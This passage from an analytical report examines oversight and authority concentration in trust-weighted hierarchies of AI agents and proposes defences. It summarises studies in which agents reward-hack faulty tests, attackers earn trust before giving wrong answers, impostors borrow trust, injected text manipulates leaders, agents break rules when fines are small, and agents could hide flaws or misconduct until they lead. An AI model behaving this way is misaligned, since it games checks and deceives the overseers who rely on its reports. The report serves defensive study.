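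The argument for human fallback is therefore strongest when irreversible actions wait for approval. The software can then ensure that review comes before the action, and block the action if the supervisor refuses. The main weakness is that the supervisor may not understand what they are approving. The argument is weakest when the human steps in after the damage has begun. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work for AI agents, and that some damage may be impossible to reverse. In those cases, limiting A's permissions beforehand protects the company better than calling someone afterwards.

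### What governments ask for

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report commissioned by Australia's industry department and published in August 2026, lists controls that organisations can choose from but makes no policy recommendations. One control is a maximum workload for each reviewer. Above that limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Reviewers should also have the authority to stop agents, cancel their access to tools and roll back their actions. Keeping some decisions for humans would help them maintain the skills they need to judge the rest.

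The report also suggests planting known mistakes among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. The company doesn't have this catch rate, and with one planted mistake an hour, it would need about 96 working hours, or 12 days, to estimate it to within about 10 percentage points. The company would also have to make sure nobody could carry out a planted request that a supervisor approved.

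Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May and June. Its guidance for organisations recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and stating the risk clearly. For high-risk actions, it suggests that organisations could require supervisors to justify their decisions in writing. This would make it harder to approve requests reflexively, but would add to the 3 minutes per case.

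IMDA also recommends tracking how often supervisors reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that supervisors approve everything, or that the agents are good. Response times are also hard to interpret. Fast responses may be a sign of fatigue, but in Yu and colleagues' study the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while approvals increased, possibly because work was piling up. The company should measure the time a supervisor spends on the case itself and compare it with the supervisor's results on planted mistakes.

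The EU AI Act is binding, and its Article 14, as *The CASE Framework* summarises it, requires oversight by people who can interpret a system, intervene and override it. The article applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the obligations for these systems. According to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, they moved back by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery.

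Agents that only fix bugs and update software libraries would probably not count as high-risk. If the company also used agents to screen job applicants, Article 14 would probably apply to those screening agents from December 2027. Having a supervisor approve every rejection without being able to examine the reasons would then be a legal problem as well as a practical one.

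## What happens when a trusted leader is wrong or compromised

Even if a supervisor must approve A's irreversible actions, A can still give every other order freely, and the members have reason to obey because A has 900 points. This can go wrong in four ways. The leader can make an honest mistake. It can read a web page or bug report that contains an attacker's instructions. It can pursue a goal of its own while doing work that earns good scores. Or someone else can send orders under A's name.

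| Failure | Effect on A's score | When it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Falls, if a check catches the mistake | After eight failures in a row, A drops below B |
| Manipulation by outside text | None at first | After someone notices the damage |
| Wrong goal, good work | May rise | Perhaps never |
| Impostor | None at first, then A gets the blame | After the impostor's work fails |

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026) measured which honest mistakes senior agents make. Eight models played judges and committee chairs, working from material the researchers had altered. The judges repeated a planted false fact in only 2.9% of rulings, since they could check it against the court record. But chairs deciding on research papers sided with three vague reviews against one detailed review in 20% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The models would sometimes have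 made the same decision from the paper alone, but they made it 17 percentage points more often, on average, when they also had the reviews.

Chairs of parliamentary inquiries also left out both of the witness's caveats in 20% to 65% of the claims they cited. A report without its caveats still reads well, so if A wrote one, the company would probably record a success.

Manipulation is harder to catch in time. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026) it can't reliably tell who is giving it an order. A got its 900 points before it opened the document, so the other agents trust its first bad order as much as its earlier ones. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of malicious text that makes an agent copy that text into its own output. A's orders could then carry the attacker's instructions to C and E.

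### A good record as evidence

Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that a new agent would misuse a leader's permissions. If such an agent behaves exactly like an honest one until it leads, a thousand clean bug fixes leave that chance at 1%. If such an agent instead slipped once in 500 tasks on average, the same record would lower the chance to about 0.14%. A long clean record is therefore good evidence against careless misconduct, but no evidence against misconduct that an agent holds back until it leads.

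Choosing leaders by score can even make an untrustworthy leader more likely. Suppose 1% of agents want the position for their own ends. If all of them reach the minimum score for leaders, but only one in five honest agents does, they make up almost 5% of the qualified agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent that completes a task properly but hides a weakness in the result for later use, and such an agent would earn points for each of those tasks.

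A leader's record can mislead even when the leader has no hidden intent, because conditions change. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models that recommended suppliers to a simulated company. The agents' instructions included an environmental regulation that required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the instructions stated only the rule, but 34% of the time when they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Fifty compliant purchases under the first instructions would not have revealed this. Neither the models' benchmark scores nor their developers' descriptions of the training predicted which models would comply.

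### One bad order, from A to E

Any of the four failures could lead to the following order. A tells C that all payment records now use the new encryption library, and that C should delete the code that reads the old format. But some backups still use the old format.

1. C has permission to edit the payment code, so it deletes the old part.
2. D runs the tests, which pass because they contain only new records.
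3. C asks E to update the documentation, and E writes that the company no longer needs the old encryption keys.
4. A asks a supervisor to delete the keys, and she finds that the documentation supports the request.

By the last step, A's error has become evidence for A's next request. Each step also looks like a success. If A has 90 in every dimension of its AgentMesh score, one success adds about 4 points to its overall score of 900.

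Tomašev and colleagues use two ideas from human organisations to explain why nobody objects. The first is the authority gradient, a term from aviation for a gap in capability, experience or authority large enough to impede communication. It can cause errors on both sides. A may assume that C knows about the backups and leave them out of the order, while C may notice the old format and say nothing. The second is the zone of indifference, the range of orders that someone carries out without thinking about them. For a language model, safety training and standing instructions set this range, and the model complies with anything that doesn't clearly break a rule. Deleting old code and updating documentation break no rule, so the order passes through C and E without either considering its effects.

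Experiments suggest that the second idea explains more than the first. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave six models roles such as school principal and teacher. The models complied with harmful requests slightly more often when the superior made them. GPT-5 complied 7.4% of the time when the superior asked and 5.2% otherwise, and the gap was below 4 points for every model. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents went along with a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time at every level of authority, and a casual remark from a few peers worked about as well as an executive order. Taking away A's title might change little, because C would probably follow the same instruction from D.

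Appealing to urgency seems to be more dangerous than appealing to rank. In Okamoto and colleagues' simulation, blunt claims of authority often made the models refuse. But when an employee mentioned a deadline, all twelve models followed the rule at most 9% of the time, at least when the instructions stated it neutrally and mentioned a small fine. The pressure came from simulated people rather than a leading agent, but an order from A marked "urgent" could well have the same effect on C.

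A leader doesn't stop agents from finding mistakes when that is their task. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, gave teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents a software specification with three planted errors. Every team found at least one error, whether it had a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader. But these agents were reviewing a document, whereas C's task is to carry out A's order.

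### One agent that never changes its mind

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use a model from sociology, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, to calculate how far one agent can pull a group. In every round, each agent updates its belief in a claim:

new belief = γ × starting belief + (1 − γ) × α × current belief + (1 − γ) × (1 − α) × average of its neighbours' beliefs

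Here γ is the agent's attachment to its initial belief, and α is its resistance to changing its current belief. The average gives more weight to neighbours the agent trusts more.

Suppose A is certain of a false claim and never changes its mind. The members start with a belief of 0 and hear only from A, with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5. Their belief rises to 0.40, then 0.56, then 0.62, and settles at 0.67. If γ is 0, it settles at 1. Abedini and colleagues prove that in this case a single agent that never changes its mind eventually convinces every agent connected to it, even if the others give it little weight.

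The agent's influence also depends on its position in the network. With the same values of γ and α, A accounts for 73% of the five agents' average belief if all messages go through it, 47% if all the agents talk to each other with equal trust, and 35% if another agent is at the centre and A is one of the four on the edge.

Abedini and colleagues tested this with six language models in groups of six. The agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and one agent, the attacker, had instructions to defend a wrong answer. On questions that the honest agents would all have got right without it, the attacker turned 65% of their answers wrong when it was at the centre, 33% when everyone was connected and 24% when it was on the edge. The formula explained 85% to 98% of the variation in how the agents' beliefs changed.

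The centre is where a leader normally sits. Adding honest agents weakens an attacker at the edge much more than one at the centre.

### Following the most trusted agent

Trust scores can protect a group from such an agent. In Abedini and colleagues' main version, every agent first answers ten questions whose answers the system's owner already knows. An agent's trust weight is the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right has a weight of 0.64. The owner attaches these weights to the agents' messages and tells the agents to follow the most trusted ones, even when the majority disagrees.

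The obvious attack on this weighting is to answer the ten questions correctly and lie afterwards. An attacker who does this gets a weight of 1, more than an honest agent who makes one mistake. The table shows how many answers the attacker turned from right to wrong, averaged over the three positions.

| Model | No trust weights | Fixed weights | Fixed weights, attacker earns trust first | Weights with random rechecks, attacker earns trust first |
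|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed trust weights reduced the damage from a crude attacker in all five models but greatly increased the damage from a patient one. GPT-OSS-120B was the hardest model to mislead without trust weights but the easiest once the attacker had earned trust, apparently because it closely followed the instruction to defer to trusted agents.

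These figures imply that fixed weights help only if the share of attackers who earn trust first is below about 8% with GPT-OSS-120B, or about half with Ministral-3-14B. A company can't know this share, but an attacker who wants to control a leader has a strong reason to earn trust first.

The last column shows the results when the owner rechecks the agents on a random 20% of later questions and updates the weights. Rechecking helped every model, but three of the five still did worse than with no trust weights. The test was a worst case, since the attacker knew exactly when the first ten questions ended. But it also favoured the defence, because rechecks need questions with known answers, and the company has few of those for A's decisions as leader.

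Under the formula, trust weights don't protect against an attacker at the centre. If C, D and E receive messages only from A, they give A all of their attention whatever its weight. The company should therefore let the members exchange messages directly. Otherwise, a fall in A's score won't affect what they believe.

### Cheating that spreads

A leader can also do harm by accepting bad work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Honest agents failed the test or reported it, while cheating agents broke the instructions by writing code that produced the answer the test expected.

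Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' work. Among agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but a rejected cheat in the record still showed other agents how to pass the test, and 34% of the agents that saw one cheated.

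Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The results depended heavily on the task and also varied by model. None of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem cheated, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

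The study tested only peers. The condition closest to testing a leader changed the label on the cheat to "accepted by the project lead", but no agent led the others or gave orders. In the company's group, A accepts work. If the label has the same effect there, C, D and E could learn to cheat from one careless acceptance by A.

Trust scores would then reward the wrong agents. With the figures from the section on scoring, C's score would rise from 600 to 615 for an accepted cheat, or fall to 590 for an honest report that the software counts as a failure. After enough rounds, the cheaters would rank highest and one of them could become leader. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

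### Impostors

An impostor uses a trust score that another agent earned. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this from the leader's side in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*. A leading agent divided work among four others, one of which had a harmful goal. They changed the labels that showed whether each agent belonged to the leader's own model family. The leader obtained the harmful agent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. When another agent contradicted the harmful advice, leaders still acted on it in 72% of cases on average.

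In a test with MiniMax-M3 as leader, proving that the labels were genuine raised the harm score under all three software frameworks, in one case from 17.6 to 24.1 out of 100, because a proven label was more convincing. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures but reduced harm in only one framework.

Signatures are still useful. If A signs its orders, and software rejects unsigned ones before C reads them, an attacker can't give orders just by writing "message from A" in a document. But an attacker may have stolen A's key or manipulated A itself. C should therefore see that an order is valid without seeing "900 points, verified partner" beside it. AgentMesh's alarm for sudden changes might expose a careless impostor before its work fails.

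### Defences

The simplest defence is to let members refuse orders. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when an order is technically allowed but doubtful in context, and then to challenge it or ask a human. The company could require C to ask what still uses a piece of code before deleting it. Even a neutral question can help. Okamoto and colleagues had a simulated employee ask agents, "can you double-check that?" Agents that had broken the rule often corrected themselves, while those that had followed it stuck to their answer 80% to 100% of the time. One model, GLM 4.7 Flash, instead tended to abandon correct answers.

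Objections have to come early. In Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents still cheated after an honest agent's warning if the record hadn't yet accepted the cheat, and 82% did if it had. The warning also had to reach the team chat, because a note beside the code in the record made almost no difference. Refusal also has a drawback. In the example with the formula, raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 would halve A's pull on the members from 67% to 33%, even when A is right.

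A second agent could check A's orders, but it may simply agree. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, a second chair reviewed the first chair's recommendation on each paper using the same documents. The two decisions matched in 933 of 944 cases. When the researchers told the second chair to decide independently, the decisions still matched in 891 of 939. The checker should therefore reach its own conclusion before it sees A's. It does better with a clear rule to apply, as Vaid's reviewer had.

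Correction also has to come before the members act. In Mao and colleagues' study, harmful advice still spread in 13.4% of tasks when leaders received contradicting evidence and changed course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when they changed course afterwards. Once an agent had completed a harmful action, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases.

Using a different model for the checker probably helps. In the same study, leaders still preferred the harmful advice in 24% of tasks when the correction came from an agent of their own model family, but in only 3.3% when it came from another family. Because the corrections weren't assigned at random, the true difference may be smaller. The company also can't pick a checker by brand. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's tests, but he cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

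Penalties usually come too late to prevent the first harm. If A gives 20 orders an hour and the company takes three hours to discover a bad one, A gives 60 orders before it loses any points. AgentMesh's largest deduction for a violation would then lower A's score from 900 to 800, which equals B's score and still counts as "trusted". The rule to replace a leader immediately after a serious violation therefore matters more than the deduction.

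Penalties can still influence the other agents, but the size of the effect varies between studies. In Vaid's experiments, when a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In Okamoto and colleagues' simulation, news that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. The effect may have been smaller in Vaid's experiments because his agents could still see the working cheat. If so, the company should also delete the cheat from the record, though Vaid hasn't tested that.

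Announcing the size of a penalty in advance could backfire. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the purchasing rule less once it was told that the fine was small, perhaps because breaking the rule then seemed worth the fine. If agents were told that a violation of medium severity would lose them 50 points, some might accept the loss to finish a task on time.

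## How authority concentrates in a few agents

A bad leader does more damage if it holds most of a group's authority and keeps it for a long time. A trust-weighted hierarchy could produce such leaders even if no agent seeks power, because an agent's score depends partly on how much work it has had. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents with high scores get most of the work.
2. Work produces positive signals, which raise scores.
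3. Agents without work lose points.
4. The leader influences who gets work and whose work counts as good.
5. So an early lead grows, whether or not the leading agent is better.

### A lead that starts with a coin toss

The default settings in Microsoft's AgentMesh show how quickly authority could concentrate. An agent's score rises by 5 points for each positive signal and falls by 2 points for every hour without one. Suppose X and Y are equally good agents that both start at 500. A coin toss gives X the first task. After that, one task arrives every hour and goes to the agent with the higher score.

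| Hours | X (one success an hour) | Y (idle) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 505 | 498 |
| 40 | 700 | 420 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 300 |

These figures are an illustration, not a measurement. They leave out the five dimensions of the score and assume that X never fails.

After one hour, Y's score is already below 500, the default threshold for ordinary actions. Unless the company lowers that threshold, Y can't do the work that would restore its score. Just after hour 100, Y drops below 300 and the system revokes its credentials. By then X has the highest possible score, and its advantage over Y came only from winning a coin toss.

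A group of agents can also lose points overall when it has too little work. If five agents share one task an hour, the busy agent gains 5 points while the other four lose 8 between them. Even if they took turns, each would lose an average of 0.6 points an hour. An agent needs a success in about two hours out of seven to keep its score steady, so one task an hour can support at most three agents. The amount of work therefore limits how many agents can stay trusted, however many of them are good.

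### How well the evidence supports the argument

Work can concentrate even among identical agents. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran groups of 8 to 512 agents, all with the same model, instructions and tools, on coding, planning and other tasks. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and close to 1 if one agent does everything. The coefficient rose from 0.20 in groups of 8 to 0.39 in groups of 512, where the busiest tenth of the agents did 29% of the work.

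Their explanation is that agents prefer to respond to intermediate results that others have already responded to:

chance of attracting the next response ∝ (responses so far)^β

If β is 0, earlier responses don't affect which result attracts the next one. If β is 1, a result with ten responses is ten times as likely to attract the next response as a result with one. Venkatesh and Cui estimated that β was above 0 and grew with group size. Agents whose results attracted early responses stayed busy.

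Ability can't explain this inequality, although some agents may have taken on more important parts of the task. The word "elites" in the title is a little strong, because at 512 agents the effective number of contributors was still 64% of the group, or about 330.

An agent's role can affect its influence more than its ability does. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), agents sent each other messages, and each receiver decided how much further communication the sender deserved. When the agents differed only in their models, those with stronger models usually became more influential. But "explainers" outranked "verifiers" that ran on the same model, and usually outranked verifiers that ran on a stronger one. In the company's group, D tests the code that C writes, so D's role could limit its influence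 however good it is.

However, the software in this experiment chose which agents met based partly on how much their type had already communicated, so Zhang and Krishnamurthy built some of the feedback into the experiment. Only the receivers' decisions came from the models.

How the company treats failures determines whether work raises an agent's score. In the simplified example, X loses only the 2 points for an hour without success when it fails a task, so it could fail five tasks out of seven without its score falling. The older AgentMesh rule would prevent this, because each failure cancels five successes. A moving average also weakens the feedback, because a busy agent's quality score settles near its success rate and further successes then add little.

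Designers can choose whether agents lose points for being idle. Under Microsoft's calibration guide, agents lose nothing in their first seven idle days, so Y would still have 500 points at hour 100. But X's score would still rise, and X would keep getting all the work.

The evidence on leaders is indirect. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle et al., 2026), five agents discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds. One or a few agents usually dominated the final answer, and an agent's confidence relative to the others was one of the best predictors of its influence. A leader that is very sure who did good work might therefore persuade the others. But none of these experiments gave a leader control over other agents' scores, so this premise remains largely untested.

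The premises support a narrower conclusion than the one in the list. Feedback can keep an adequate agent ahead of a better one that never gets the chance to show its ability. It won't keep a terrible agent in charge if the penalties for failure are reasonable, because that agent's failures will lower its score.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the share of decisions or votes that the top agent holds. The Herfindahl index takes account of all the agents by adding up their squared shares. For votes weighted by the trust scores of A to E, which total 3,000, the shares are 30%, 26.7%, 20%, 13.3% and 10%:

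0.30² + 0.267² + 0.20² + 0.133² + 0.10² = 0.23

The index is 1 if one agent holds everything and 1/n if n agents have equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of agents with equal shares that would produce the same concentration, which is 4.4 here.

*SoK* (2025), a review of blockchain decentralisation measures, defines the Nakamoto coefficient as the smallest number of parties that together control more than half of the resources. A and B together hold 56.7% of the weighted votes, enough to decide without the others, so the coefficient is 2.

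The last column of the table shows an invented example in which A makes 70 of the group's 100 decisions in a month, B makes 15, C makes 10, D makes 5 and E makes none.

| Measure | Equal votes | Votes weighted by score | Decisions in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top agent's share | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Smallest group able to decide alone | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The scores are only slightly more concentrated than equal votes, but the decisions are much more concentrated, because a leader makes most of them even if its lead is small. The company should therefore measure the concentration of decisions rather than scores. It should also count important decisions separately, since agent A could make only 5% of all decisions and still make every irreversible one.

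The threshold depends on the voting rule. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (2026) also counts the accounts needed to reach one third and two thirds of the total. Under the two-thirds rule from the section on elections, A and B together could still block any decision.

No single measure of concentration is enough. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) points out that the Nakamoto coefficient doesn't measure how power is spread outside the smallest deciding group. The coefficient can also miss differences within that group. Among five agents, for example, it is 2 whether A and B have 26% each or 49% each. If the other three share the rest equally, the Herfindahl index is 0.21 in the first case and 0.48 in the second.

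All these measures count agents separately even if they run on the same model. If A, C and D shared a model, that model would hold 63% of the weighted votes, and the index would rise from 0.23 to 0.48. The company should repeat the calculation with agents grouped by model, by supplier and by sponsor.

### When a few agents should decide

Concentrating authority makes sense if one agent is much better than the rest. In the earlier example of voting weights, a voter who was right 90% of the time did better alone than in an equal vote with four others who were each right 60% of the time.

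A large group can reverse this result. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, about 61 vote correctly on average, and a correct majority needs only 51. The standard deviation is about 5 votes, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls at least two standard deviations below average. The majority is therefore right about 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the expert.

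About 40 such voters would match the expert. The company has only five agents, so it should let A decide technical questions if A is that much better.

Large groups of voters are less useful when many of them share a model. Suppose the 101 voters are copies of five models, about 20 copies of each, and copies of the same model always agree. The group is then no more accurate than five voters, and its majority is right only 68% of the time. Even with a correlation of just 0.1 between any two votes, 101 voters would be only about as accurate as nine independent ones, or right about 73% of the time. Bause and colleagues warn that agreement can reflect a shared bias rather than independent confirmation.

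They also find that following one agent is better than averaging everyone's answers when the gain from its expertise is larger than the benefit of combining different opinions. In one of their cases, each agent knows the answers to a different part of the questions and guesses at the rest. Suppose there are five agents and four possible answers. The agent that knows the correct answer gives it a probability of 90%, while each of the others gives it 25%, so the average is 38%.

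The group can choose one agent to follow, but it may choose the wrong one. If the score rewards high confidence in the right answer, as theirs does, following one agent scores better than averaging as long as the group picks the wrong agent less than about 68% of the time. If only the top answer matters, averaging is better, because the right answer's 38% is still more than any wrong answer gets. The case for concentrating authority depends partly on whether the company needs a well-calibrated probability or just a decision.

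In the discussions that Bause and colleagues studied, influence also shifted between agents from one question to the next. Concentration that shifts in this way is less worrying than a permanent leader, because different agents can dominate when their knowledge is relevant.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy reduced the flow of messages from the favoured type of agent to the other type. This modestly improved the group's answers when the favoured agents were less reliable than the others, but made the answers worse when the favoured agents were more reliable. A company that spreads authority without checking which agents are more reliable could therefore do harm.

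### Why delegating to better voters can backfire

In liquid democracy, each voter can either vote or pass the vote to someone else, who can pass it on again. This resembles a trust-weighted hierarchy in which members delegate to whichever agent they trust most. In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) asked whether such delegation makes a group more likely to choose the right one of two answers.

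In the simplest example, one central voter is right 80% of the time and many others are right two thirds of the time. If everyone votes, a large group is almost certain to be right. If everyone else delegates to the central voter, the group is right only 80% of the time. Each delegated vote goes to a better voter, but the group loses the benefit of many separate judgements.

Kahng and colleagues prove that no local method of delegation satisfies both "positive gain" and "do no harm". Positive gain means that delegation clearly helps in at least some large groups. Do no harm means that any loss compared with direct voting shrinks to zero as the group grows. A method is local if each voter decides based on what it knows about its own contacts, without anyone tracking where the votes end up.

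The proof constructs a group in which a few central voters receive so many votes that the group is wrong whenever all of them are wrong, even though direct voting would almost certainly have been right. If there are k central voters and each is right with probability p, the loss in accuracy compared with direct voting approaches (1 − p)^k. With three central voters who are each right 55% of the time, the loss is 0.45³, or about 9%.

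The solution to this problem is to limit how many votes anyone can receive. More accurate trust scores wouldn't solve it, because the proof already assumes that votes go only to voters who really are better. Kahng and colleagues describe a central procedure that caps votes in this way, and prove that it satisfies both conditions provided no voter is almost always right or almost always wrong. But the cap has to grow extremely slowly with the size of the group. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that even among millions of voters, each delegate could hold only a handful of votes.

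*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021), however, shows that delegation is very likely to be harmless if it raises the voters' average competence by a fixed amount and the largest delegate's share of the votes shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

These theorems concern large groups, and the effect is small in a group of five. If one agent is right 80% of the time and the other four are right two thirds of the time, direct voting is right 83% of the time and full delegation to the best agent is right 80% of the time. The company would lose little accuracy by letting the best agent decide, and it would save the other four agents' time.

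A single score creates a further danger if agents react differently to the same event. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, study voters who delegate before receiving a public report that may be accurate or misleading. Suppose half of a large group is right 99% of the time after an accurate report but only 45% of the time after a misleading one, while the other half is right 65% of the time either way. If both kinds of report are equally common, the first half is right 72% of the time on average, so the steadier half delegates to it.

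After a misleading report, agents that are wrong more often than right hold all the votes, so a large group will almost certainly choose the wrong answer. If everyone had voted, the average accuracy would have been 55%, which is enough for a large group to almost certainly be right. Spreading the votes among many delegates doesn't help here, because the same report misleads all of them.

Gilbert and colleagues propose delegating only to voters who are better in every situation. The company could do something similar by keeping separate scores for routine work and for work with unreliable information. However, few agents may be better at everything, in which case almost no agent would delegate.

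### Concentration in real delegated systems

In practice, delegated votes do concentrate in a few people. The German Pirate Party let its members delegate votes online, and Kahng and colleagues cite a report in *Der Spiegel* that one professor collected so many that his "vote was like a decree". *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) studied the party's system and found that its most powerful members often voted with the majority instead of using their full power to change results. Their restraint is reassuring, but they could have used that power.

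Newer evidence comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens and can delegate those votes. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) has data on delegated votes for 52 of them. The largest delegate controlled 45% of the delegated votes on average, and in the median DAO two delegates were enough for a majority. Two were also enough in the company's group with weighted votes, although DAOs can have far more delegates.

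The study warns that these figures measure the power to decide, not whether large delegates work together. The choice of measure also matters. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports a Gini coefficient of voting power of 0.99 for both the Uniswap and ENS DAOs, but reaching a majority took 16 delegates in Uniswap and only one in ENS.

Feedback could cause this concentration, but so could the fact that some members own far more tokens than others to begin with. *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024) found that more active voters received more delegated votes. This fits the premise that busy agents attract more authority, but sensible members would also delegate this way if active voters were better informed.

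### Remedies and their costs

The company can assign some tasks at random. Suppose A succeeds at 95% of tasks and the other four agents at 80%. If A did 1,000 tasks, 50 would fail. If A did 900 and the company divided the other 100 at random among all five agents, about 62 would fail, or 12 more.

In return, the company could find out whether A's lead reflects merit, because A's score wouldn't affect who got the random tasks. It would need about 75 random tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 95% and 80%. At one task an hour, with a tenth of them assigned randomly, this would take about five months. Randomly assigning only easily reversible tasks would reduce the harm from failures, but the company would then learn only about that kind of work.

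Random tasks alone don't stop idle agents from losing points. An agent that gets only one task in 50 hours gains 5 points and loses 98. The company would also have to slow the decay, for example with the seven idle days that the calibration guide allows.

The company could also stop the decay at 500, the score of an unknown agent. An agent that has been idle for weeks is harder to judge, but idleness isn't evidence that it is bad. Agents already below 500 would keep their scores, so a bad agent couldn't recover by waiting. Either change lets agents keep points for skills that may be out of date, so the company should give returning agents a trial task.

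A cap on scores limits how much voting power an agent can get from a high score. If no agent's vote could count for more than 600, A and B would hold 1,200 of 2,500 votes and would need a third agent for a majority. But C's vote would then count as much as A's, even if A were much better. Capping only the votes is better than capping the scores themselves, because the company could still see the difference between A and C when it assigns difficult work.

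Members could also name several agents they would accept as delegates. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) proposes letting an algorithm choose among each voter's options so that no delegate becomes too powerful. In the paper's theoretical analysis and simulations, this greatly reduces the largest delegate's weight. At the company, C could name both A and B as suitable reviewers, and the software would pick whichever had reviewed less, but C would sometimes get its second choice.

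The leader would have less influence over scores if different agents assigned, did and evaluated the work. For example, A could assign a repair, C could carry it out and D could judge it without knowing who did it. If checking takes a third as long as the work, the group would spend a quarter of its time on checks. The evaluator also needs authority, since verifiers had less influence than explainers in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks. D's verdict should therefore count toward C's score without A's approval.

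The company could require several agents to approve important decisions. If each approver independently catches 60% of bad orders, one lets 40% through and two let 16% through. But if each also wrongly rejects 5% of good orders, two approvers would block almost 10% of them. Two copies of the same model that always agreed would let through 40% of bad orders, the same as one approver.

Another remedy is to make agents merge competing lines of work. Venkatesh and Cui added a rule that required this when new branches grew much faster than the group was merging them. The rule reduced the share of work done by the busiest agents and raised task success by 2% to 12%, depending on the task and the structure of the group. However, each merge requires extra work by a model, and merging too early could discard a good idea. The rule also leaves the leader's formal authority unchanged.

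Rotation and term limits deal with that authority directly. If A and B took turns, the company would learn how well B leads, which it can't do while A stays in office. If 5% of A's plans failed and 8% of B's did, alternating would add an average of 1.5 failures per hundred plans, and each new leader would need time to catch up. Rotating among all five agents would spread authority more evenly, but it would put E in charge a fifth of the time despite its score of 300.

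A term limit lets A keep its lead in points, so the company also has to keep a successor qualified. If B got no work during A's term, its points could decay until it no longer qualified, as happened over an idle weekend in the section on scoring, and a human would have to take over when the term ended.
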